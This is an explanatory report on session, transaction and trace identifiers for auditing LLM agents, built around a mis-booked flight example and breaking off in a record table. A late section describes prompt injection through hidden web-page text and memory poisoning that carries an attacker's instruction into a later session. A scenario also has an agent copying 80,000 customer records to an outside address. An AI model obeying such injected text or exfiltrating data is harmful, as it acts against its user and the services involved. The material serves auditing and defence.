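# Session identifiers and transaction IDs for tracing and auditing LLM agents

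## What an agent does and what identifies its actions

In this report, an agent is a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) running in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions in other systems. Agents book travel, edit code and pay for goods, mostly by sending requests to services, which are outside systems such as a bank, an airline or a code host. The AI provider is the company that runs the model or the agent for a user. A session identifier is a string that names one continuous run of an agent for one user. A transaction identifier is a string that names a single operation, such as one payment or one change to a database.

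A service that receives a request from an agent often cannot identify which agent sent it, in which run, or on whose instruction. Researchers and engineers have therefore proposed that agents attach identifiers to their requests. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual runs of AI systems and compares them to aircraft tail numbers, which inspectors can use to look up the maintenance and incident history of a particular aircraft.

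### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user types an instruction, and the agent's software sends it to the model in a prompt that also contains standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software, not the model, executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

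Codex gives each tool call a call_id and repeats it on the result so that the software can pair the two. In Bolin's example, the call's arguments are a command to print a file and the folder in which to run it. The call_id sits outside those arguments, so the program that prints the file never receives it. Similarly, an airline's booking system doesn't receive an identifier unless someone puts one into the request itself.

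A run has continuity because the agent's software, not the model, keeps a growing list of messages, calls and results. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request and does not use the option that would let OpenAI's server connect a request to earlier ones. When the list gets too long, the software replaces it with a shorter one, a step Bolin calls compaction. After that, the user's original words may be missing from the prompt, and an investigator who wants them needs a copy saved elsewhere.

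### What an ordinary log contains

A typical service log records each request's account, API key (a secret string that a program presents to gain access), IP address, time and operation. None of these identifies a particular agent run. Chan and colleagues observe that an account distinguishes between users, but not between the agents that one user may be running at once. An API key belongs to a user or a device and works for only one service, so it can't be used to trace a run from an airline to a bank.

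*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) finds the same limit in OAuth tokens, which give a program access to a user's account without the user's password. Such a token cannot link an agent's activity across services or link a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) to its parent. IP addresses change, and several people can share one.

Some agents also send a name in the line of a web request where browsers and other programs identify themselves, but anyone can copy that name. Current practice is inconsistent, with some operators relying on these names and others on published lists of IP addresses, according to *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a working document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

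*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting. Seven had stable name strings and published IP ranges that a service could check a request against. Six used strings that resemble the Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The review involved no testing, so the counts may miss agents that identify themselves without public documentation of it.

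The AI provider may have the missing information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the provider can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a service sees only the part that concerns it. The paper adds that a provider may choose not to keep what it sees, out of respect for the user's privacy.

### A cheap flight that turned into business class

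*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example that combines these gaps. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which means that the two engineers submitted it themselves and it has no standing as a standard. In the example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but it is unclear who should provide it.

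The user's agent may have passed on the destination and the date but dropped the word "cheap". The agency's agent may have received the word and picked a business fare anyway. Or the agency's agent may have asked for the cheapest economy seat and the airline's agent booked the wrong class. Each fault lies with a different company, but an ordinary airline log could hold the same line for all three: the agency's account, the agency's key, an address, a time and one business-class seat. The bank's log holds even less. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the typical entry as "payment executed", with no link to what the user wanted, who approved it or who handled the task along the way.

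If the user's AI provider kept the conversation, it could show whether its own agent passed on the word "cheap", but not what the agency's agent did next. The agency may have a detailed log, but if it handles thousands of requests an hour, it still needs a way to find the entries for this ticket. Each company can honestly point to its own records and blame one of the others.

### Six values in one request

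The request below illustrates what the agency's agent might send to the airline. Some field names follow the sample records of Kühlewind and Birkholz, who stress that those names are placeholders. In real traffic, several of these values would travel in headers or inside a signed token rather than in the request body.

```
{
  "session_id":       "agency-run-5521",
  "transaction_id":   "booking-88310",
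  "trace_id":         "trace-f19",
  "nonce":            "q7Zt41xB",
  "idempotency_key":  "book-once-7c3",

  "actor":            "agency-agent-7",
  "on_behalf_of":     "user-123",
  "operation":        "book_flight",
  "fare":             "business, non-cancellable",

  "credential": {
    "scope":       ["flights.book"],
    "expires_at":  "2026-10-07T10:30:00Z",
    "signature":   "jW0c9..."
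  }
}
```

| Value | Question that the recipient can answer with it | Stays the same for |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | Which run of the agent sent this? | the whole run |
| Transaction identifier | Which operation is this? | one operation, in every record of it |
| Trace identifier | Which original request set this off? | everything that one request causes, at every company |
| Nonce | Has this very message arrived before? | one message |
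| Idempotency key | Has the service already carried out this request? | all attempts at one operation |
| Credential | What proves who is calling, or what the caller may do? | until it expires or someone revokes it |

It is easy to confuse the session identifier with the trace identifier. The one in the sample, agency-run-5521, names the run of the agency's agent. The user's own agent ran elsewhere, under another provider, and has a different session identifier. The trace identifier is the value that both would share, because the user's request for a cheap flight caused both runs. It works the other way round too: if the user goes on to ask for a hotel in the same conversation, the session identifier stays and a new trace begins. (Where exactly a session starts and ends is less obvious than this suggests.)

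The nonce and the idempotency key handle different kinds of repetition. If the connection drops after the agency's agent sends a booking, the agent's software tries again with a new nonce and the same idempotency key. The airline accepts the message because the nonce is new, but it recognizes the key and returns the existing booking instead of selling a second seat. If a thief copies the original message and resends it unchanged, the airline can reject it because it has already seen the nonce.

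The sample puts its session identifier explicitly in the request, and a recent change to the Model Context Protocol gives developers a reason to do the same. The protocol is an open standard through which many agents reach databases and outside tools. Servers could use its session identifiers to recognise a returning client, but the version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports. The gain is mostly operational. According to the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), a server that used to need a shared store of sessions can now run behind a plain load balancer, which spreads requests over many machines. Each request must now carry its own context, in its metadata or in the parameters of the tool call, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Developers who want a session identifier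 therefore have to add one themselves. The old identifier did not necessarily identify one run of an agent anyway, because it named a relation between a client and a server.

### Identifying an agent and authorising it

The credential is the only one of the six values that proves anything. A session identifier is a label that anyone writing a request can add. Identifying an agent means establishing which one is calling, while authorising it means establishing what it may do, and a service can do either without the other. An airline should refuse a correctly labelled request from an agent with no right to book. If ten agents share a valid API key, an airline that receives the key knows that the booking is allowed but not which agent made it.

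Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a scheme in which the platform that runs an agent signs the agent's web requests and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks the signatures. A sample signature from WorkOS, a software vendor, includes the identifier of the signing key, a nonce and an expiry one hour after creation. A valid signature is good evidence of which platform sent the request. Because the platform, not the user, signs the request, the signature isn't evidence that the user wanted a business-class seat.

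*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes joining the two. The user creates a digital authorisation for a specific agent, and the service can verify it. The authorisation can contain a unique identifier for the running agent and a list of what the agent may do. This would let the airline check that the request came from an agent with the user's permission to book flights.

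Even so, it would not have prevented the wrong ticket, because the sample credential covers "flights.book", which includes business-class seats. The agency's agent identified itself and had permission, but it bought something the user did not ask for. A tighter permission, such as one with a price limit, would have caught this error, but users will not think of every limit in advance. To catch the errors that limits miss, someone has to compare the booking with the user's instruction afterwards, so the records must lead back to that instruction.

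### Where the proposal came from

An early version of this idea appears in OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which briefly suggests that each running agent could have a unique identifier, like a business registration, with information about the user who answers for it. OpenAI wanted identification to be optional in many circumstances to limit surveillance, but to let other parties demand it when private data or money is at stake.

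Three papers by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors then set out the idea in full for the first time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It notes that an identifier in a request to a service could be a simple header. It presents the measures as options to study and does not call for immediate adoption.

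*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 with a more detailed proposal for identifying a single run, which Chan and colleagues call an instance. Two runs of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. An ID in their scheme consists of a unique string and attributes such as safety documentation or a link to past incidents. The string could simply be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and the ID would accompany every request to a service.

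The paper is cautious about the benefits of IDs. In its hypothetical case of scam calls, investigators follow IDs from the sub-agents that placed the calls back to the agent that started them. The paper concludes that the IDs might only save time over tracking IP addresses. It recommends limited experiments and would let instances without an ID keep using services.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, January 2025) describes IDs as one of several tools outside the agent. Another is rollbacks, which void or reverse what an agent did. The paper notes that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a way to undo mistakes helps the company that builds it even if few others adopt it.

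### Four purposes

Identifiers are supposed to do four jobs, and the flight gives each of them a concrete test.

A session identifier should let a service, such as an airline, identify the run that booked a seat and report it to someone who can stop it. Revoking an API key shuts an agent out of one service, but the agent can keep using others. Chan and colleagues imagine several services reporting the same ID to the provider, which can then shut down that run.

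Identifiers should *link to context*. An investigator should be able to trace the ticket back through the agency to the user's words and find the step where the word "cheap" was dropped.

Identifiers should help people undo what went wrong. If the same run also reserved a hotel and a hire car to fit the flight, someone has to find those bookings before cancelling them. The non-cancellable ticket is harder to undo, since an identifier can locate the booking but does not make it refundable.

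They should also support an *audit* by someone who trusts none of the three companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records can be useful, but that an outsider can't rely on them alone. They want the user's side, the agents and the services each to record their own part, with a shared identifier to connect the entries. They concede that their architecture has no remedy if the airline refuses to record what happened at its end.

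## What counts as one session

Chan and colleagues define a session, which they call an instance, by its context window and initial user. The context window is the text a model has available when it produces its next output: the user's words, the model's earlier answers and the results of tool calls. The user can be a person, a group or another program. For most purposes, an instance is roughly one chat with a chatbot.

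The paper defines an instance this way because an agent's behaviour depends on its history. A safety test of the underlying model gives an airline some information about every agent that uses that model, whereas a malfunction an hour ago is mainly evidence about the run in which it happened. The paper therefore treats two instances as causally independent unless they interact or change something they share, such as the same user's bank account.

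Companies already identify several things that resemble a session. The table applies each of them to the business-class ticket.

| What the identifier names | What it covers | What it leaves open about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | every product that uses the model | which product, user and run |
| Piece of software | every user of one product | which user and run |
| User account | everything one user does with the product | which of the user's runs |
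| Running process | whatever that process handles, which may be several users' runs or part of one | which run, and what happened before the process started |
| Session | one history, begun by one user | which step in that history went wrong |

A session is most similar to a running process, but it can outlast the process. For example, a second process could load Codex's saved list of messages and continue where the first stopped.

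Chan and colleagues would write their two-part identifier as system_identifier:instance_identifier, where a system is a model together with the software that runs it. The identifier cheapfare-3:7f41 would refer to run 7f41 of a system called cheapfare-3. A service could use the instance identifier to report a single run and the system identifier to refuse every run of a faulty version.

### Software or a running copy of it

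OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, mostly identifies software. A program registers with the server that issues tokens, which gives it a client identifier. McGuinness (2026) points out in the individual Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* that an agent platform registers once and then runs many agents at the same time under that identifier.

McGuinness's *Client instances are actors not new clients* describes a hypothetical breach in which an agent acting for a user called Alice copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The agent's token is valid, Alice approved the access, and the log contains the client identifier. But the vendor runs thousands of copies of the agent, and the log doesn't show which copy did it or whether another agent had started that copy. Alice's employer can't tell whether stopping one copy would be enough or whether the vendor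 has to cut off the whole product.

The draft that McGuinness published in May 2026 leaves the client identifier unchanged and identifies the running copy in a signed statement, which travels in an existing OAuth field. If every copy were registered as a separate client instead, McGuinness estimates that 1,000 agents each starting five sub-agents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. Services would also lose track of the application they had approved.

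Engineers at the IETF are still discussing the distinction between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. The IETF (2026) minutes of an OAuth working group meeting on 1 June contain the note "Instance identifier separate from class identifier". They also record a question about whether the group could simply adopt the identities that another working group, WIMSE, is developing for running programs. The two groups held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. In Flanagan's view, the community has not always been precise about whether it means the software or an instance of it.

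As an example, Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent created. Flanagan reports no decision, but argues that the answer depends on what the information is for, since a service can check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it.

Definitions of an instance also differ. McGuinness's blog post counts a container (an isolated copy of a program), a single run of a cloud function or an installed copy on a laptop as an instance, but explicitly excludes a user session. By that definition, one instance can serve many customers. If the booking agency's container was handling forty travellers, the agency could use its identifier to find the container, but not to tell whose conversation led to the ticket. The later draft defines an agent instance more broadly, as "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime", three things that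 can start and end at different times.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, uses "session" differently, to mean a context that two or more parties share. It gives each agent a lasting Agent-ID and its owner an Owner-ID. A Session-ID identifies the shared context, and a Task-ID identifies a piece of work. A user who books a flight and a hotel in one conversation could have one session with two tasks. If the user comes back the next day to finish the flight booking, that task spans two sessions. Simple exchanges may have no Session-ID at all.

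These differences matter when an investigator combines logs. The agency's session_id might identify a container while the AI provider's identifies a conversation, and the investigator couldn't tell this from the two strings. The investigator also depends on whoever issues the identifiers. McGuinness's draft requires each identifier to be unique and to stay the same when the agent changes its cryptographic keys. It also forbids reassigning an identifier to another agent while the original agent is active or an audit might still need the identifier. But a platform could give a whole pool of agents one identifier, and the server that issues the tokens would have no direct way to detect this.

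### Branches, copies and sub-agents

If the user dislikes the first itinerary and asks for another answer to the same message, Chan and colleagues count this as a new instance, because the two versions of the conversation can now develop separately. Each branch gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. An investigator who has only the identifier of the branch that bought the ticket may miss the most important message, the user's request for a cheap flight. The user sent it before the split, so it may be on file only under the ancestor's identifier.

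Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier when a user reopens a saved chat, since earlier incidents can help explain what the agent does next. They would also accept a new identifier linked to the old one. Keeping the old one gives a chat reopened over several months a single identifier, so an investigator needs timestamps to find the right day. Chan and colleagues mention that later schemes could identify the part of an instance between two points in time.

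The provider may upgrade the model before the user returns. The paper says that the system identifier should change when the underlying model changes, so only the first half of the identifier would change. A search for the full original string would then find only the part of the chat before the upgrade. McGuinness's draft avoids this by recording the model in a separate field. But that field describes the main model the agent is set up to use, and the platform may send individual steps to other models, so the field can't establish which model chose the business-class fare.

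Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional examples, also produces a new system identifier, with a link to the original system's. If a service has blocked the original system but doesn't follow that link, it will let the fine-tuned version through. The investigator would often like to know what the additional examples contained, but Chan and colleagues are reluctant to put this in an ID because some providers look at customers' training data only to detect abuse and comply with the law.

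Software can also combine several agents into a composite. In the paper's example, a program makes two users' instances debate each other and reports the result to both users. The composite gets a new identifier that links to those of the original agents, because each agent can continue on its own. This scheme works only if the provider runs the software that combines the agents. If a user runs it on a home computer, the provider sees two ordinary sessions, and an investigator who starts from one may never learn about the other.

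A sub-agent is a separate instance with a link to the agent that started it. In the scam-call scenario, the sub-agents may run at different AI providers, so investigators need records from several companies to follow the links. McGuinness's draft keeps the parent agent's entry in each token that a sub-agent obtains, so a compromised agent can't use sub-agents to hide its involvement. This protection applies only when the sub-agent requests its own token under the scheme. If it uses its parent's token, the service can identify only the parent.

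The diagram shows how these rulings could apply to the flight. The names are invented.

```
cheapfare-3:7f41            user asks for a cheap flight
├── cheapfare-3:8a02        first answer, which the user rejects
└── cheapfare-3:8a03        second answer, which leads to the booking
    └── hotelfinder-1:c550  sub-agent that reserves a hotel
```

An ancestor link leads from a session to the one it came from, and a descendant link leads the other way. An investigator can trace the hotel reservation up through 8a03 to the user's request in 7f41. If 8a03 is faulty, the provider can trace down from it to the hotel sub-agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers include both kinds of link in an ID, partly as a simple way to test whether identifying single instances is useful.

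They also note that ancestor links make the exact definition of an instance less important. Whether a branch is defined to include everything before the split or to begin at the split, an investigator can reach the same information as long as the link works.

But a user can break the links without any technical skill by pasting the text of an old chat into a new one. Under the paper's definition, the new session is a branch of the old one, but the provider sees a fresh chat with no ancestor. The user may only have wanted an uncluttered chat. Chan and colleagues say that a provider could look for similarities between one user's sessions, but they consider this more invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. This comparison would also fail if the user pasted the text into another company's agent, because neither company would have both conversations.

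### Shortened and restored histories

In long-running agents, compaction regularly replaces older material in the context window with a summary, without any action by the user. Chan and colleagues do not say whether this starts a new session. Their short definition refers to the context window, most of which has just been replaced, but their fuller definition, in an appendix, refers to the history of interaction, which continues. The better reading seems to be that the session keeps its identifier, since a new one at each compaction would divide a task at points that mean nothing to the user.

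The same identifier can lead an investigator to the right session without showing what was in the model's context when it acted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) examines this kind of loss at the points where an agent's software moves information between the prompt, the full transcript, long-term memory and the outside world. Compaction is one of these points. In tests by Wang and colleagues, which the paper cites, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set, and "cheap" is a constraint of that kind.

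Summaries can also drop identifiers, although Shah and Kathrotia don't report how often. If the agent's software adds the session identifier to every request automatically, a summary can't remove it. A booking number or trace identifier that appears only in the prompt is more vulnerable, because the model has to copy it into later tool calls. If a summary leaves it out, the agent may change the hotel reservation without any reference to the flight that made the change necessary.

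Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software record which identifiers and constraints survived each compaction and keep a pointer to the full transcript. A program can check identifiers by comparing strings before and after compaction. In their tests, recording a compaction with this comparison took a median of about 82 microseconds. Constraints are harder to check because a summary may reword them, so checking them takes another model call.

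Restoring a session to an earlier state causes a different problem. Suppose the agent's software notices the wrong booking and returns the session to the point before it. Two of Chan and colleagues' rulings could apply. If this counts as reloading a saved chat, the session keeps its identifier, and the airline's log then contains a booking under that identifier which the agent's current history doesn't mention. If it counts as a new branch, the session gets a new identifier and the investigator needs the ancestor link to find the abandoned booking. The paper doesn't say which applies. (Restoring the agent's history does not cancel the ticket, which is a separate problem.)

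The abandoned branch can still influence the agent. A server that runs a model often stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed in a KV cache. The agent's software may delete the abandoned steps from the conversation while the server keeps the calculations based on them. Zhang and Yang, whose experiment Shah and Kathrotia cite, tested seven families of open-weight models. In 25 of 63 audited cases, the leftover cache changed a decision that the rollback should have protected, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

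This weakens the assumption that separate branches don't affect each other. Chan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that two instances on one GPU might interfere. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly on servers that keep a session's state between requests, and less on servers that reuse stored calculations only when the text matches exactly. The 25 cases therefore don't show how often the fault occurs in agents in general.

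The proposed remedy is to record, each time the software restores a saved state, which versions of the files, transcript and memory it used and which server cache and session belonged to them. An investigator can then check whether all of them went back to the same point. Commercial providers often hide the state of the cache from customers, in which case the software can only note that the information is missing and resend the whole prompt in a way that avoids the old cache.

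### Instructions from outside the session

An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions an attacker has hidden there (prompt injection). Chan and colleagues don't treat the hijacked agent as a new instance, so it keeps its ID and the provider can still match services' reports to it, which helps in stopping the agent. But the ID may mislead anyone assigning blame, because it leads to the user who started the session, not to the attacker. McGuinness similarly concedes that the draft, though it can show which agent acted, doesn't limit what a hijacked agent does with the permissions it already has.

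To separate the user's part from the attacker's, an investigator has to know the source of each piece of text in the session. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the agent's software label each piece with its source when it arrives and keep the label through later summaries. The software has to add the label because an attacker could write a false source into the page.

Long-term memory can carry an attacker's text from one session into another. Shah and Kathrotia describe an agent that reads a page with a hidden instruction. The page is long enough to trigger a compaction, which drops one of the user's constraints. The agent then saves some of the page's content to memory. In a later session, it retrieves that content and does something the user had prohibited. An auditor who looks up the later session by its identifier finds a conversation in which nobody mentioned the page.

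Chan and colleagues say that their short definition of an instance doesn't account for memory, and they give no rule for linking two sessions that share only a memory. Under Shah and Kathrotia's proposal, a memory entry would carry the identifiers of the text it came from. The provider would also have to keep the relevant parts of the old transcript for as long as the memory exists, or the identifiers would refer to text that is no longer available.

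Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated agent runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a dropped constraint, an incomplete restoration or an injected instruction. With the full records, their software found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. The 98.3% is likely too high for live use, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and they have not yet tested the system on live agents in production. Still, the drop to 48.3% is reasonable evidence that an investigator needs the links between pieces of text as well as the name of the session.

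## Linking an action to the instruction that caused it

The links Shah and Kathrotia tested connect pieces of text inside one agent's software. The business-class ticket involved three companies, so an investigator has to trace the airline booking back to a sentence the user typed at a different firm. Engineers face a similar problem when one click on a website starts work on many machines and they need to find the slow or broken one. They use distributed tracing, which Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using for agents, with some additions.

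### How a trace identifier travels

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard format for this. (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web.) Suppose that all three companies in the flight example use it. The user's message reaches the AI provider without any trace information, so the provider's software generates a random trace identifier. It then adds a header to the request that the user's agent sends to the booking agency:

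```
traceparent: 00-5f1c9a0e7b3d42688e14c07fa2d96b35-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01
```

Hyphens separate the four fields.

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | the version of the header format |
| trace-id | 5f1c...6b35 (32 characters) | everything that this one request causes |
| parent-id | a1b2c3d4e5f60718 | the caller's own piece of work |
| trace-flags | 01 | the caller may have kept a record |

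The agency's software keeps the trace-id and generates a new identifier for its own piece of work. It saves a record with both values and the parent-id that it received. When the agency's agent calls the airline, the header has the same trace-id, but the parent-id is now the agency's:

```
traceparent: 00-5f1c9a0e7b3d42688e14c07fa2d96b35-3c9e07d15ab84f26-01
```

The airline's software does the same. Each company now has a record, which engineers call a span. An investigator can collect all spans with the same trace-id and use each parent-id to find the span above it:

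```
trace 5f1c...6b35
└── a1b2c3d4e5f60718          user's agent
    └── 3c9e07d15ab84f26      agency's agent
        └── 7d20f4b98e6c1a53  airline's booking
```

As http.dev explains, the spans form a tree because one piece of work can cause several others. If the agency's agent had asked two airlines for fares, both airlines' spans would have 3c9e07d15ab84f26 as their parent. The agent's software, not the model, adds the header.

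According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), traces often break because one system loses the information or starts a new trace. W3C's standard allows systems to start a new trace, for example to stop outsiders from linking a customer's requests, but W3C asks companies to do this rarely. If the airline started a new trace when it received the request, its records would have a different trace-id, and an investigator would depend on the airline to match it to the original.

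Many companies also record only a sample of their traffic because recording everything is expensive. W3C gives one trace in 100 as an example. That is enough for an engineer to find out why a website is slow, but if a customer disputes one ticket, there is a 99% chance that the record doesn't exist. The flag in the header doesn't solve this because it is only a recommendation, which the recipient may ignore.

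W3C's charter listed Level 2, a revised version of the format, as a Candidate Recommendation (a late draft) in August 2025. Sundaram wrote on a W3C mailing list that Level 2 adds a flag to mark trace-ids whose last seven bytes are random, which helps systems decide what to sample. The current header is sent only with requests, but the charter also includes plans for a way to return trace information in responses. That could give the agency the airline's identifier for the booking.

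### What the records contain about an agent

A span for an ordinary web request contains things like its duration and whether it failed. For agents, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, has added fields. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists them, and these are the most relevant to the ticket:

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| gen_ai.agent.id | an agent |
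| gen_ai.agent.version | the version of that agent |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | a conversation, session or thread |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | one tool call |
| gen_ai.workflow.name | a named workflow, which may involve several agents |

OpenTelemetry's conversation field is its closest equivalent to a session identifier. The definition treats "conversation", "session" and "thread" as the same thing, so it doesn't specify whether a branched or reopened chat gets a new value. OpenTelemetry defines the agent field as the unique identifier of the agent, but doesn't specify whether "agent" means the software or one running copy.

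Companies can follow the conventions and still leave out the text of the conversation, which an investigator most wants. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every span to name the operation and the AI provider, but requires a conversation identifier only when one is available. The text is optional because prompts often contain private information. A fully conforming trace of the flight could therefore list each call to a model and the number of tokens it used, but omit the instruction containing the word "cheap".

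The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by 21 August. Wang, who writes from the viewpoint of a vendor, TrueFoundry, also warns that the spans appear only if the agent's software produces them. Some products already do this. According to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code fills in the conversation field itself.

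The website software Drupal shows what happens without a shared convention. Its developers put the identifiers of users, agents and sub-agents into tags with their own prefixes. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* says that every dashboard has to decode those prefixes and rebuild the sequence of calls. One change introduced a prefix that no existing tool could read. The proposed fix is to copy the thread's identifier into OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.conversation.id` field. This problem arose within a single project, and three competing travel companies would have less reason to agree on names.

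OpenTelemetry's fields also stay in the records of the company that created them. The traceparent header has no field for a conversation identifier. W3C is developing a separate format, Baggage, for sending such values with a request, and as of August 2025 it was a Candidate Recommendation too.

### Who acted, for whom and with what permission

A complete tree of spans would show that the agency's work led to the airline's booking, but not who the user was, which agents acted for that user or whether they had permission. Some of these omissions are deliberate, because W3C forbids companies from putting personal information in its headers. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that trace context needs extensions for identity, delegation (passing authority from one party to another) and the current state of authorisation.

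OAuth already has a place for the names. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one access token for another. The agency's agent could present the token it got from the user's agent to an authorisation server, which would issue a new token for use at the airline. The new token can identify the user as its subject and the agency's agent in a field called act, short for "actor". An earlier actor goes in a second act field inside the first:

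```
{
  "sub": "user-123",
  "aud": "airline.example",
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "cheapfare-3"
    }
  }
}
```

The airline can see from this that agency-agent-7 is acting for user-123, and that cheapfare-3, the user's own agent, acted before it. When the airline decides whether to accept the request, RFC 8693 lets it consider only the token's main fields and the outermost actor. The inner names are just for information. An investigator would want them, but the standard doesn't require the authorisation server to include them.

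The token has no trace identifier, so an investigator can't easily match it to the spans. Kühlewind and Birkholz add an "audit" field to their sample token, containing the trace identifier, the identifier of the record that led to the request, and a plain list of the parties involved. The same values could also be sent in HTTP headers, such as Audit-Trace-ID and Audit-Delegation-Chain. The delegation chain would then exist both as a plain list, which is easy to search, and as nested act fields in a signed token. The draft leaves the relationship between the two to future specifications. If they disagreed, the token would be better evidence because its issuer signed it.

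The draft is also inconsistent about the token's sub field. Its text puts a human user there, as in the example above, but its sample token has the agent there. The samples are only illustrations, but a program that reads the user from sub would record the agent as the customer if it received a token like the sample.

Another IETF draft, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, version 11, 30 July 2026), covers requests after they enter a company. When the agency's request arrives, a server at the airline would replace the incoming access token with a short-lived signed token that contains a transaction identifier, called txn. The seat database, the payment system and the ticketing system would each receive that token and could log the same txn. Because the token is signed, none of them could change the identifier without detection. The scheme is for systems within one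 trust domain, usually one company, so the txn doesn't connect the airline's records to the agency's.

### Identifiers in agent protocols

According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), handles replaced the session identifiers that the protocol dropped in July. A server that needs to keep state between calls creates a handle, a string that the agent passes back as an ordinary argument in later tool calls. For example, if the airline's server opened a shopping basket, it might return the handle basket-41, which the agent would include when it added a seat and again when it paid.

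A handle connects the calls that concern one basket. It isn't a session identifier, because one run of an agent could open three baskets, and two runs could share a basket if somebody passed the handle on. Compaction can also drop a handle, like any other identifier the model has to copy.

The new version asks client programs to identify themselves on every request, so the airline can log a name, but the client supplies that name itself. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for the protocol also cover W3C's trace context. The airline could use this to connect its record of the basket to the user's request, although individual products may not have implemented it. For long-running work, the protocol has tasks, which became an optional extension in the same release. Each task has an identifier that the client uses to ask for the result later.

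Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents give work to other agents. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the agent that receives the work creates a task identifier for it, and a context identifier groups related tasks. If the user's agent asked the agency for a flight and then a hotel, the agency would create two tasks in one context. The agency's request to the airline would create a further task with its own identifier, which the user's agent might never see. To connect the tasks, all three companies would still need to pass on a trace identifier.

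### Four types of record

The identifiers above help an investigator find records, but those records may not contain anything useful. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September 2026 draft therefore specifies what companies should write down, in four types of record.

An *interaction record* contains the prompts, model answers, approvals and refusals exchanged between people and agents. It can also include messages between two agents. In the flight example, only this type of record would preserve the word "cheap".

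An *action record* describes an operation as observed in the system where it took effect, such as an airline's booking system. It contains the request the airline received, which may differ from what the agent later reports sending.

A *delegation record* states who passed authority to whom, for what purpose and with what limits. As authority moves down the chain, parties may add records but may not remove or reorder the earlier parties.

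An *authorisation transition record* lists an agent's old and new permissions, the event that caused the change and the person or program responsible. These records matter most for long-running agents. The draft mentions a procurement agent that orders stock for weeks while managers approve some purchases and change the rules for others. By replaying the records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do on any given day.

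Every record has its own event_id, the trace_id and a parent_id. The parent_id refers to an earlier record, so the record of a purchase can point to the message that prompted it. The parent ID in W3C's header instead refers to a piece of work on a computer.

The draft leaves sessions to the agent's own software. If the user wrote "I'm short of money this month" three messages before asking for a flight, that remark belongs to an earlier request and probably to a different trace, so an investigator would need the session identifier to find it.

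### The flight, record by record

The table shows what the companies might have recorded if the agency's agent caused the error. All records have the trace identifier trace-f19. The names are invented, and the layout is simpler than the draft's.

| Record | Parent | Kept by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | none | AI provider | The user asks for "a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 November" |
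| auth-001 | int-001 | AI provider | The user approves a change from searching for flights to searching and booking |
| int-002 | int-001 | AI provider | The user's agent asks the agency's agent for "the cheapest seat to Lisbon on 12 November" |
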